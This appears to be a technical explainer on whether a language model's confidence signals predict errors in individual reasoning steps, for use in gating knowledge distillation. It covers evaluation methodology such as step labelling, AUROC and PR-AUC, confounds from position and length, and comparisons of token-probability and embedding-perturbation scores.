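# Whether a language model's confidence predicts the errors in its own reasoning steps

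## Why a learner would need its supervisor's confidence to be informative

Large language models work through mathematical and planning problems by writing out their reasoning step by step. Developers often use a stronger model to train a weaker one on such reasoning, which is called knowledge distillation. The stronger model is the supervisor (or "teacher") and the weaker one is the learner (or "student"). The probabilities a supervisor assigns to its own words, or a percentage it writes down on request, can serve as measures of its confidence. These measures can help a learner decide when to follow the supervisor only if they are lower on the steps the supervisor gets wrong.

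Suppose a supervisor solves an algebra problem in ten steps, and in the fourth it expands −2(x − 5) as −2x − 10 instead of −2x + 10. The remaining six steps follow correctly from the faulty line, and the final answer is wrong. Nine of the ten steps are therefore right given the steps before them. Step four is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong given the steps before it, and in this example it is the only one.

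### What the learner receives

In the simplest form of distillation, the learner trains on reasoning steps written by the supervisor. Training raises the probability that the learner will reproduce this text token by token (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), and it gives a minus sign the same weight as every other token.

On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The learner writes its own attempt, and the supervisor supplies, at every position in that attempt, a probability for each possible next token. The AllSpark Team (2026), in *Verify Before You Distill*, gives the training signal for a token that the learner has written as

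β × [log P(token | supervisor) − log P(token | learner)],

where both models see the same preceding text and β sets the scale. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, a negative value less likely. Suppose that the learner, having written −2x, gives the plus sign a probability of 0.6 and the minus sign 0.4, and correctly writes the plus. The supervisor gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The signal for the plus sign is then the logarithm of 0.1/0.6, about −1.8 before scaling, and the update pushes the learner away from a correct step. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula, which measures only how far apart the two models are.

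### Better on average, worse at a given step

This applies even when the supervisor is more accurate than the learner. Suppose the supervisor gets 90% of steps right, the learner gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. Over ten steps, the supervisor makes no mistakes 35% of the time and the learner 11%. Yet in a thousand steps the supervisor makes 100 errors, and the learner would have gotten about 80 of those steps right on its own. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the actual number is lower than 80, but not zero.

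On-policy distillation adds a difficulty because the supervisor has to continue from the learner's text, including any mistakes. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) argues that a model's ability to solve problems from a clean start does not show that it can guide well from such text. A larger supervisor is not always better either. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, for a 1.7-billion-parameter learner, a 4-billion-parameter supervisor trained with reinforcement learning gave significantly worse guidance than its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart.

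Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, measure this problem token by token. They let the learner continue many times from each candidate token and record how often it reaches a correct answer. The supervisor's advantage at that position is the average success rate weighted by the supervisor's token probabilities, minus the same average weighted by the learner's. If in the algebra problem the learner goes on to succeed 80% of the time after the plus sign and 5% after the minus sign, the supervisor's average is 0.125, the learner's is 0.5, and the advantage is −0.375, so following the supervisor there would make the learner less likely to succeed.

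They also compared the direction of the distillation update with the direction that would most raise the learner's success. The learners were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, tested on BoolQ, a set of true/false reading questions. Across more than 80,000 token positions for each learner, the average agreement was about +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, with a standard deviation between 0.83 and 0.91. The guidance therefore helped slightly on average, but its effect at individual tokens varied widely between helpful and harmful.

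In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 responses by Qwen3-1.7B to mathematics problems and found the position in each where a 4-billion-parameter supervisor disagreed most with the learner. They replaced the learner's token there with the supervisor's preferred one and let the learner finish. The final answer changed from wrong to right in 9.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.8%. The results include no baseline in which the learner keeps its own token and rewrites the ending, so some of the changes in both directions may be noise. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that a stronger model's preference is safe to adopt wherever the two models differ.

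The same paper proves that the effect is possible. On some two-step tasks, a small training update towards the supervisor lowers the learner's reward even though the supervisor's own reward is higher. This can happen without the supervisor making an error, because it may take a route that it can finish but the learner cannot. Screening the supervisor's steps for correctness would not prevent this kind of harm, however good the confidence signal used to screen them.

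### The deference gate

In ordinary distillation, the learner follows the supervisor on every step. With a deference gate, it follows the supervisor only on steps where the supervisor's confidence signal passes a threshold. A confidence signal is any number from the model that should rise with its chance of being right. On the remaining steps, the learner keeps its own move, learns from another source or skips the update.

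Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?* that the best available weight for each token in the training loss is the probability that the supervisor's target is reliable in that context. Nobody can observe this probability during training, so a confidence gate uses the supervisor's own confidence instead.

Some existing methods adjust the supervisor's influence by degrees instead of switching it on and off. *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta for agents that act over many turns, scales the training signal for each turn by the average probability of the supervisor's most likely token. The paper reasons that the learner's early mistakes can lead it into situations where the supervisor is unreliable, and that a flat distribution over next tokens will reveal this. *I-SDPO* (2026) also gives less weight to tokens on which the supervisor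 spreads its probability widely, but cautions that such a rule "cannot correct a confidently biased teacher".

All these rules depend on confidence being lower on the steps the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor is still right on 90% of steps and the learner on 80%, and the gate blocks 100 of every 1,000 steps, on which the learner makes its own move. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the supervisor would have got 90 of the blocked steps right and the learner gets 80, so the gate loses ten correct steps. It breaks even when 20 of the 100 blocked steps are supervisor errors, which is twice the overall error rate. In practice the required error rate is probably higher, since a step that is hard for the supervisor tends to be hard for the learner too.

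A supervisor's confidence can fail to predict its errors in two ways. The supervisor can make a sign error with full confidence, or it can have low confidence in a correct step because several continuations would work equally well. That second ambiguity is central to Liu and colleagues' case against using entropy alone.

Four kinds of signal could be used for the gate. Token probabilities, and the token entropy that summarises them, show how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote over the alternatives. Stated confidence is a percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is. Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that agree. Semantic entropy groups repeated samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, so differences in wording alone do not count as doubt.

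### Calibration and discrimination

If the supervisor assigns 90% confidence to each of its thousand steps and 900 are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability matches the frequency. But that confidence can't help a gate separate right steps from wrong ones. Line four, which has a wrong sign, gets the same 90% as the nine correct lines around it, so a threshold of 85% admits all ten and a threshold of 95% blocks all ten. The signal lacks discrimination, the capacity to rank wrong steps below right ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy has zero calibration error but carries no information about any single case.

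A supervisor's confidence can also be poorly calibrated and still distinguish right steps from wrong ones. If the supervisor assigns 99% confidence to every right step and 97% to every wrong one, it is grossly overconfident about its errors, but a threshold of 98% separates the two groups perfectly.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for a gate because poor calibration is much easier to fix. With a sample of steps whose correctness is known, one can map scores of 99% and 97% to realistic values. If this rescaling preserves the order of the scores and the threshold is adjusted to match, the gate's decisions stay the same. But rescaling can't rank the steps if they all have the same score.

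Calibration comes second, and is used to set the threshold. In the running example, the learner should follow the supervisor wherever the supervisor's chance of being right exceeds the learner's own 80%. Comparing the supervisor's score with that 80% makes sense only if the score is a real probability of being right. On a new kind of problem with no labelled steps yet, the user has no basis for choosing the threshold unless the calibration carries over from earlier problems.

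Measurements show the gap between the two properties. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example from question answering in which a model with a well-calibrated signal must discard more than half of its valid answers to reduce the share of wrong ones from 25% to 5%. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports results even closer to the case of a constant 90%. Across 13 models and 17,420 self-evaluations on four question sets, average confidence differed by only 0.005 between correct and incorrect judgements, and it was higher on the incorrect ones in 21 of 52 pairings of model and question set.

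Readers should check which property a paper calls "calibration". *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Whole answers and single steps

Much of the optimism about model confidence goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. They also found that a 52-billion-parameter model, when asked whether its own answers were true, could distinguish the correct ones from the wrong ones to a useful degree. They expected such findings to support "self or intermodel supervision". Their evidence concerned whole answers, however. Even on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written working, the model judged the complete solution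 rather than its individual steps.

A right answer can follow a wrong step. If the supervisor had made a second sign error at step seven that cancelled the one at step four, its answer would have been correct despite two wrong steps. *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models sometimes reach correct answers through erroneous steps, and that in mathematical proofs and planning the final result alone does not reveal which steps were sound. A wrong answer can also follow mostly right steps. A signal that gave all ten lines of the original chain a low score would succeed in a test of whether it predicts wrong answers, but if used as a gate, it would block nine good steps to stop one bad one.

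A confidence signal that reflects only the difficulty of a problem can also rank right answers above wrong ones rather well. But it would be high throughout easy problems, low throughout hard ones and flat within each chain, so it could never show which step was wrong. Kadavath and colleagues raised a related worry about another predictor in their study, which estimates, before any answer exists, whether the model will get a question right. They noted that it might have learned how hard questions are in general and little about the model itself.

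Even if a signal separates right from wrong equally well on solutions and steps, its flags will be correct less often on steps, because errors are rarer there. If 90% of steps are right and errors are independent, 10% of steps are wrong, but 65% of ten-step solutions contain a mistake. Suppose the signal flags half of whatever is wrong and a quarter of whatever is right. Among 1,000 solutions, it flags 325 flawed ones and about 88 sound ones, so nearly four flags in five are correct. Among 1,000 steps, it flags 50 wrong ones and 225 right ones, so fewer than one flag in five is correct. That is just below the 20% at which the gate broke even, so using the signal on steps would leave the learner slightly worse off.

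The AllSpark Team tested whether a distillation supervisor's confidence predicted its reliability on whole prompts. For each of 2,400 mathematics prompts and 2,400 code prompts, it drew ten answers from the supervisor and counted the prompt as reliable if at least seven passed an automatic check. In mathematics, the supervisor's confidence was higher on a randomly chosen reliable prompt than on a randomly chosen unreliable one 73% of the time. In code, it was higher 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gating individual steps by confidence requires the same comparison between steps within a single chain, with every step judged correct or incorrect.

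## How to test a confidence signal on individual steps

The test has four parts.

1. Split each chain of reasoning into steps.
2. Have a person or another model label the steps right or wrong without seeing the confidence signal.
3. Compute the signal for each step without using the labels or the reference answer.
4. Measure how well the signal ranks wrong steps below right ones.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Applied to steps, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The AllSpark Team made the same comparison between prompts. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

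Hiding the confidence signal from labellers keeps it from biasing their labels. A labeller who sees "60%" beside a step will probably check that step harder and find more mistakes there, which makes confidence look more predictive than it is. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four open models to write a percentage after every step, then removed the percentages before passing the solutions to a judge.

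### Splitting a chain into steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line. Ni and colleagues prompt for the same format, asking for one self-contained operation and its result per line. Models that write long free-form reasoning before they answer can't be made to follow this format, so for those models Ni and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of annotated solutions from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the models' own paragraph breaks too irregular, so they deleted all of them and had a 72-billion-parameter model insert new ones.

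How a chain is split into steps affects the AUROC. With splitting by line, if one line both expands −2(x − 5) and solves the equation, a sign error shares a label with several valid moves. Splitting by sentence produces many steps like "Now we simplify", which are hardly ever wrong, so the AUROC depends partly on the confidence scores given to this filler. AUROCs from chains split in different ways are therefore hard to compare.

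### Where the labels come from

Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the largest set of human step labels. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a model built on GPT-4 wrote for competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covers steps that are subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. Anyone using the data has to decide how to treat neutral steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) counts them as right, which leaves 129 of its 1,152 steps (11.2%) wrong.

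When building PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues preferred to show labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by their best automatic checker. The dataset is therefore not a random sample of a model's mistakes. Because the checker had already rated these solutions highly, a confidence signal may do worse on their errors than on a supervisor's ordinary errors.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each. They hesitated on hard problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded any solution on which no three annotators agreed, which removed about 30%. Among the remaining solutions, the first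 three annotators agreed on 96% of the error-free ones for GSM8K (school mathematics), but on only 48% of the faulty ones for Omni-MATH (Olympiad level). The labels are good partly because the team removed the solutions that annotators couldn't agree on, but a supervisor in real use will encounter such solutions too.

Expert labelling is slow. Ni and colleagues' annotators often needed more than five minutes for one step of a proof or a travel plan. Most experiments therefore use a strong model as judge and give it the reference answer. Ni and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which agreed with the human labels on about 95% of 17,067 PRM800K steps and about 90% of another 1,000 steps from proofs, planning and question answering. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that labelled every PRM800K step correct would have scored 89% if 11% of them were wrong,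 as in the smaller sample.

Theron avoids this problem by testing faulty and clean solutions separately. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was given reference solutions for 200 ProcessBench items from GSM8K and MATH. It identified the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and passed 97 of 100 clean ones. ProcessBench has been public since 2024, so the judge's training data may have included some of these labels. Theron also checked 30 of the experiment's own wrong-answer solutions by hand, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on the exact step in 28. Those solutions were new, but the sample is small, so the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 79% to 98%. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, similarly found that GPT-5.6 matched human inspection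 on 93.9% of 180 mathematics and logic responses.

Forced continuation labels a step without a judge. A model finishes the solution many times from the end of that step, and the share of correct answers determines the label. Armandpour and colleagues tested single tokens similarly. *VisualPRM* (2025) used 16 continuations per step to label about two million steps on problems with images, and marked about 10% of them as incorrect. It used the labels to train a process reward model, a separate model that scores reasoning steps.

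This procedure measures whether a model can still reach the answer, which it can often do even from a wrong step. Theron's four models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, continued from just after their own first errors and still reached the right answer in between 3% (Phi-4) and 21% (Qwen2.5-7B) of attempts. The threshold for counting a step as correct therefore matters. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. If 16 continuations each succeed 21% of the time, at least one will succeed 98% of the time. If they each succeed 3% of the time, at least one will succeed 39% of the time. Both results are lower in practice because success rates differ from step to step, but such a rule would still pass many wrong steps.

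A threshold of half the continuations would work better on Theron's problems. The models finished correctly 70% to 94% of the time when they continued from error-free partial solutions of the same depth with a confidence of 95% written in. But the models could already solve these problems on some attempts. On harder problems, few continuations reach the right answer even after a correct step. Comparing the success rate just before a step with the rate just after it accounts for the problem's difficulty. With 16 samples, however, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so only large drops can be distinguished from noise.

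A correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct steps when the problem is harder. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Forced continuation can still be the more relevant test for a deference gate, provided the supervisor continues from the learner's text, as in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). The test then measures whether the supervisor can still reach the answer from that text.

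### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Labelling mistakes that have nothing to do with confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of steps labelled wrong that are really right, and b the share of steps labelled right that are really wrong. Then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong and a judge mislabels 5% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones. It labels 140 steps as wrong, but 45 of them are right. So a, the share of steps labelled wrong that are right, is 0.32, while b, the share of steps labelled right that are wrong, is only about 0.006. The multiplier is 0.67, so a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.70. Even with 95% accuracy, the judge's errors reduce the signal's measured advantage over chance by a third, because wrong steps are rare and mislabelled right steps therefore make up a large share of those labelled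 wrong.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the supervisor make the signal look better than it is. Suppose a signal gives low confidence to 50 of the 100 wrong steps and the same high confidence to the other 50 as to every right step. Its true AUROC is 0.75. If the judge repeats the supervisor's mistakes on 20 of the confident errors and labels them right, the measured AUROC rises to 0.81, because 20 errors that the signal missed are no longer counted as errors. This is a real risk when both models learned from similar text. A human check of steps that the judge passed and the signal rated highly would reveal the problem, but an overall agreement rate won't.

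### First errors and inherited errors

In the ten-step algebra solution, step four has the wrong sign and steps five to ten follow correctly from it. Researchers label those last six steps in different ways. Lightman et al. and Zheng et al. stop labeling at the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first error as incorrect. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* does the same, though it concedes that a later step does not always depend on every earlier one. Researchers can also judge each step separately, taking the lines before it as given.

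The table compares two hypothetical signals to show how much this choice matters. The first stays high except for a dip at step four. The second falls slightly with every step, regardless of where the errors are.

| Treatment of steps 5–10 | AUROC of the signal that dips at step 4 | AUROC of the steadily falling signal |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Judged on their own, so right | 1.00 | 0.33 |
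| Counted as wrong | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Confidence in a step should be high if the step follows validly from the one above, even if the one above is false. Counting inherited errors as wrong therefore penalises a signal that correctly drops only at the original mistake. Theron makes the same point about the confidence that models state for a single step, and also asks them for a second percentage covering all the steps so far. That percentage should stay low after an error, so it makes sense to test it against inherited errors.

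A gate that decides step by step should be tested on first errors. Blocking step four would have kept the mistake from the learner, whereas steps five to ten apply sound algebra to a wrong number. Some published labels don't make this distinction clear. Ni and colleagues instruct their judge to identify any step with an error that would prevent a correct solution, but don't specify how to label valid consequences of an earlier mistake. They also tell the judge to look for redundant reasoning, so some steps labelled "wrong" may be true but unnecessary.

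The drawback of leaving out the later steps is that the wrong step is always the last one scored in its chain. Any signal that falls steadily therefore gets a perfect score, as the table's first row shows.

### Position, difficulty and length

The position problem also appears when solutions are pooled. Suppose a supervisor gives the same confidence to every first step and slightly lower confidence to every second step.

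| Position | Right steps | Wrong steps | Confidence of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 80 | 20 | 90% |

Within each position, all steps have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the two positions gives 25 wrong steps and 175 right ones, or 4,375 pairs of one wrong and one right step. The wrong step has lower confidence in 1,900 pairs, ties in 2,075 and has higher confidence in 400. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.67. The signal reflects only that second steps go wrong more often, and a step's position gives the same information.

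In Theron's data, step number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74 when every step from the first error onwards counted as wrong, which was higher than the AUROC of stated confidence in any of the four models. To correct for position, one can compute AUROC separately among first steps, second steps and so on, then average the results, weighted by the number of steps at each position. This lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.60 to 0.56 for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 0.51 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, so position can make confidence look either more or less predictive than it is.

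The direction of the bias depends on which errors the labels count. Inherited errors accumulate late in a chain, while first errors tend to come early. In ProcessBench, a large share of the first errors in GSM8K and MATH solutions fall in the first four steps. A confidence signal that starts low and rises as the solution progresses could therefore score well on first errors even if it doesn't respond to errors at all.

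Problem difficulty has the same effect. If "step 1" and "step 2" in the table were instead an easy problem and a hard one, the pooled AUROC would again be 0.67. Difficulty is also correlated with step position, because harder problems lead to longer solutions. Solutions in ProcessBench average about five steps for GSM8K and nearly nine for OlympiadBench, another set of Olympiad-level problems. Theron controls for both difficulty and position by using only problems that a model solved on 15% to 85% of its attempts, and by comparing the confidence change at a first error with the change at the same step number in error-free attempts at the same problem.

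Step length can distort the test, mainly for signals built from token probabilities. Suppose a step's uncertainty is that of its least certain token, and any token has a 2% chance of an uncertain spike whether or not the step is right. A ten-token step will contain a spike 18% of the time and a fifty-token step 64% of the time. Long steps also contain more operations and so more chances of a mistake, which gives the signal an AUROC above 0.5 even though it reflects only step length. Averaging over the tokens removes this effect, but then one doubtful minus sign barely changes the score of a fifty-token step.

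An easy precaution against all three is to report the AUROC of step number, step length and the problem's failure rate alongside the signal's, and to check whether the signal still separates correct steps from incorrect ones when the steps are similar in these respects.

### Reading AUROC and PR-AUC

When errors are rarer, a smaller share of flags are correct, as the earlier comparison of solutions and steps showed. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, reflects this, but AUROC does not. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are flagged. PR-AUC is the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Its chance level is the overall share of wrong steps, because that is the precision of flagging steps at random.

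The signal in the earlier comparison flagged half of the wrong steps and a quarter of the correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.625 regardless of how many steps are wrong, but its PR-AUC rises from 0.14 when 10% of steps are wrong to 0.58 when half are. Chance level in the second case is 0.50, so 0.58 is only slightly better than chance.

The chance level for PR-AUC varies widely across Ni and colleagues' test sets. For steps written by Qwen3-8B, a random score gets a PR-AUC of 0.061 on GSM8K and 0.588 on planning a day of meetings. A result of 0.5 would therefore be about eight times chance on GSM8K but worse than chance on the planning task. The published random scores also don't always match the reported share of wrong steps. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the random score is 0.116 although 18.9% of steps are wrong. It is safest to compute the chance level from exactly the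 steps that produced the result.

Both measures average over many thresholds, but a gate uses only one. The gate in the earlier example reached break-even when 20% of the steps it blocked were supervisor errors. That percentage is the gate's precision at its threshold. Anyone choosing a gate needs to know its precision and the share of steps it blocks, both measured on problems like those the learner will see.

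The number of wrong steps limits how precise any of these figures can be. The GSM8K test for Qwen3-8B has 1,056 steps, of which only about 63 are wrong. An AUROC near 0.6 would therefore have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way even if the steps were independent, but steps on the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. Theron's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole problems instead of single steps.

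### Ranking within one chain and across problems

Wen and colleagues compare sentences only within a single response, so a signal that only tracks problem difficulty gains no advantage. They take responses known to contain an error, rank each response's sentences by uncertainty, and check whether the first wrong sentence is among the most uncertain 10% or 20%. Random ranking would succeed about 10% or 20% of the time. A signal can still beat that rate by tracking a sentence's position in the response.

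A signal can rank the steps within each chain perfectly and still be of little use to a gate that blocks every step below a fixed threshold. Suppose a supervisor gives nine right steps on one problem a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong step 0.8. On a harder problem, it gives nine right steps 0.6 and the wrong step 0.5. AUROC across the two chains is only 0.75, because the error on the easier problem scores higher than every right step on the harder one. A threshold of 0.85 stops both errors but also blocks every right step in the second chain, while a threshold of 0.55 lets the first error through.

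Wen and colleagues warn that their scores may not be comparable across questions, and suggest first using a separate measure to decide which responses are doubtful. Without that measure, ranking the sentences in a response would flag the least certain one even when the solution is flawless. A gate could also compare each step with the average for its own chain. This is possible in on-policy distillation, where the learner finishes its attempt before the supervisor scores it, but a supervisor guiding a solution as it is written can only compare a step with those so far.

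## Token probabilities and entropy

Token probabilities take the least computation to obtain of any confidence signal. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so anyone running the model can read them without computing anything more.

### Signals for a single token

Suppose, as before, that the supervisor has written −2x. It gives the minus sign a probability of 0.9 and the plus sign 0.1, then writes the minus sign. Four numbers summarise its confidence at this position (all logarithms are natural).

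| Signal | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | P(token), for the token that the model wrote | 0.90 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log P(token) | 0.105 |
| Token entropy | −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary | 0.325 |
| Margin | highest probability minus second highest | 0.80 |

Negative log-likelihood is zero for a token with probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely.

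Entropy and margin can rank uncertainty differently. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If one token has 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the margin is 0.49 and the entropy is 2.65. The two-way tie is the more uncertain case by margin but not by entropy.

In on-policy distillation, the learner generates the token. If it writes the plus sign, the supervisor's negative log-likelihood for that token is 2.30, while the supervisor's entropy is still 0.325. The high negative log-likelihood shows that the supervisor assigns more probability to a different token, and it would be just as high if the supervisor were confidently wrong. A gate based on the supervisor's uncertainty at that position should therefore use entropy or the margin.

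### From tokens to a step

A gate needs one confidence score per step, so the token probabilities have to be combined. Suppose one ten-token step has nine tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.4, and another has all ten at 0.9. The first step has the higher mean probability (0.931 versus 0.9) but the lower minimum (0.4 versus 0.9), so which step scores as more confident depends on how the probabilities are combined.

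| Step score | Nine tokens at 0.99, one at 0.4 | Ten tokens at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean negative log-likelihood | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Maximum negative log-likelihood | 0.916 | 0.105 |
| Mean probability of the lowest tenth of tokens | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The step with ten tokens at 0.9 has a slightly higher mean uncertainty, but the step with the single doubtful token has a much higher maximum. The maximum suits cases where one wrong sign spoils a step, but it also rises with step length.

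Averaging the lowest tenth of token probabilities is a compromise between taking the minimum and averaging them all. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to score whole solutions in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, on the grounds that most tokens are generic and have high probability whether or not the reasoning is good. In a ten-token step, the lowest tenth is the minimum. In a fifty-token step with one token at 0.4 and the rest at 0.99, it covers five tokens and averages 0.87, so the doubtful token lowers the score much less than it would if the minimum were used.

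In the same study, Pathak and colleagues found that high token probability does not guarantee good reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini grade solutions from nine open models on six question sets. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average grade rose from 85.7 out of 100 among the most confident half of solutions to 88.5 among the most confident tenth. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it fell from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of that model's most confident solutions had the right answer.

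### Low probability without a reasoning error

A token can have a low probability because several wordings would do equally well. Wen and colleagues describe a logic puzzle in which football players swap positions. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, the goalkeeper. Llama-3.1-8B incorrectly writes that Claire is now left midfielder instead of right midfielder. The model gave "left" a probability of 0.77 and "right" 0.22.

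Later the model begins its conclusion with "At the end of the match". It gave "At" a probability of 0.25, "After" 0.22 and "Now" 0.17, and all three openings lead to the same statement about Claire. Yet every signal in the table above marks the harmless "At" as less certain than "left". The negative log-likelihood is 1.38 for "At" and 0.26 for "left", and the margins are 0.03 and 0.55. If no other token was more likely than "Now", the entropy is at least 1.6 at "At", compared with about 0.6 at "left".

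Entropy can also be high when there is more than one valid method. To solve −2(x − 5) = 6, one can expand the bracket or divide both sides by −2. A supervisor that splits its probability evenly between "Expand" and "Divide" has an entropy of 0.69 at the start of the step, even though it may complete the step correctly with either method. Such choices tend to come at the beginning of a sentence, so many correct steps contain at least one, and the maximum entropy over the step's tokens will reflect it.

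Some methods try to remove this variation. CCP discounts alternatives that mean the same thing and ignores function words such as "at". TokenSAR gives more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning.

Low confidence in a correct step can also reflect a real risk of error. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a model correctly simplified an equation to y = −2x/7 − 34/7 but had low confidence in the 34. When the model wrote the step again from the same starting point, it made an error 60% of the time, usually by writing 32 instead. A gate that blocked the original step would still have withheld a correct step from the learner.

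### Perturbing the context

Wen and colleagues propose a score that depends less on wording. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. To compute the score, they slightly alter the embeddings of the question and the solution, run the model over the same text again, and measure how much the probability of each written token changes.

The random version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to all embeddings, repeats this 20 times, and takes the variance of each token's log-probability. In the football example, one such change lowers the probability of "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and that of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248. On the log scale, the drop for "left" is more than six times as large. "Left" has to follow from what the text says about Alice and Claire, whereas "At" would fit almost any conclusion.

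For small noise, the score has a simple approximation:

variance of log P(token) ≈ σ² × ‖gradient of log P(token) with respect to the earlier embeddings‖²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The score therefore measures how steeply the token's log-probability changes with the text before it.

The adversarial version replaces the noise with a single deliberate change. It computes the direction in which the log-probability of the whole solution falls, moves every embedding coordinate by 0.0001 in that direction, and scores each token by the drop in its own log-probability. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring took 0.28 seconds per response, compared with 0.90 seconds for the random version and 12.79 seconds to write the response.

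*TokUR*, a related method from 2026, makes small random changes to the model's weights instead of the embeddings.

### Finding the first wrong sentence

Wen and colleagues tested these scores on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using math problems from MATH and logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. For each model and subject, they collected 300 responses that contained a reasoning error and ranked the sentences within each response, as described earlier.

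Each cell below gives the percentage of responses whose first wrong sentence was in the most uncertain 10% of sentences, then the percentage for the most uncertain 20%. "Maximum" and "mean" are ways of combining the token values in a sentence.

| Score | Llama, maths | Qwen, maths | Mistral, maths | Llama, logic | Qwen, logic | Mistral, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood, maximum | 19 / 30 | 21 / 38 | 16 / 28 | 21 / 41 | 27 / 50 | 15 / 32 |
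| Entropy, maximum | 20 / 34 | 23 / 41 | 14 / 24 | 18 / 39 | 25 / 50 | 13 / 30 |
| Negative log-likelihood, mean | 15 / 25 | 16 / 32 | 10 / 19 | 18 / 39 | 20 / 39 | 10 / 26 |
| Entropy, mean | 15 / 27 | 15 / 35 | 10 / 19 | 19 / 41 | 19 / 39 | 12 / 27 |
| CCP | 20 / 35 | 31 / 50 | 21 / 34 | 27 / 44 | 30 / 54 | 20 / 40 |
| TokenSAR | 20 / 29 | 26 / 42 | 19 / 31 | 29 / 47 | 30 / 54 | 22 / 41 |
| Agreement across repeated samples | 21 / 28 | 20 / 32 | 15 / 21 | 23 / 38 | 31 / 44 | 16 / 30 |
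| Weight perturbation, maximum | 27 / 48 | 26 / 45 | 28 / 44 | 27 / 42 | 29 / 47 | 25 / 45 |
| Weight perturbation, mean | 21 / 35 | 19 / 35 | 23 / 42 | 22 / 40 | 23 / 42 | 24 / 39 |
| Random embedding perturbation | 40 / 54 | 33 / 50 | 31 / 50 | 33 / 50 | 38 / 55 | 28 / 46 |
| Adversarial embedding perturbation | 45 / 59 | 35 / 52 | 34 / 50 | 42 / 58 | 40 / 57 | 35 / 50 |

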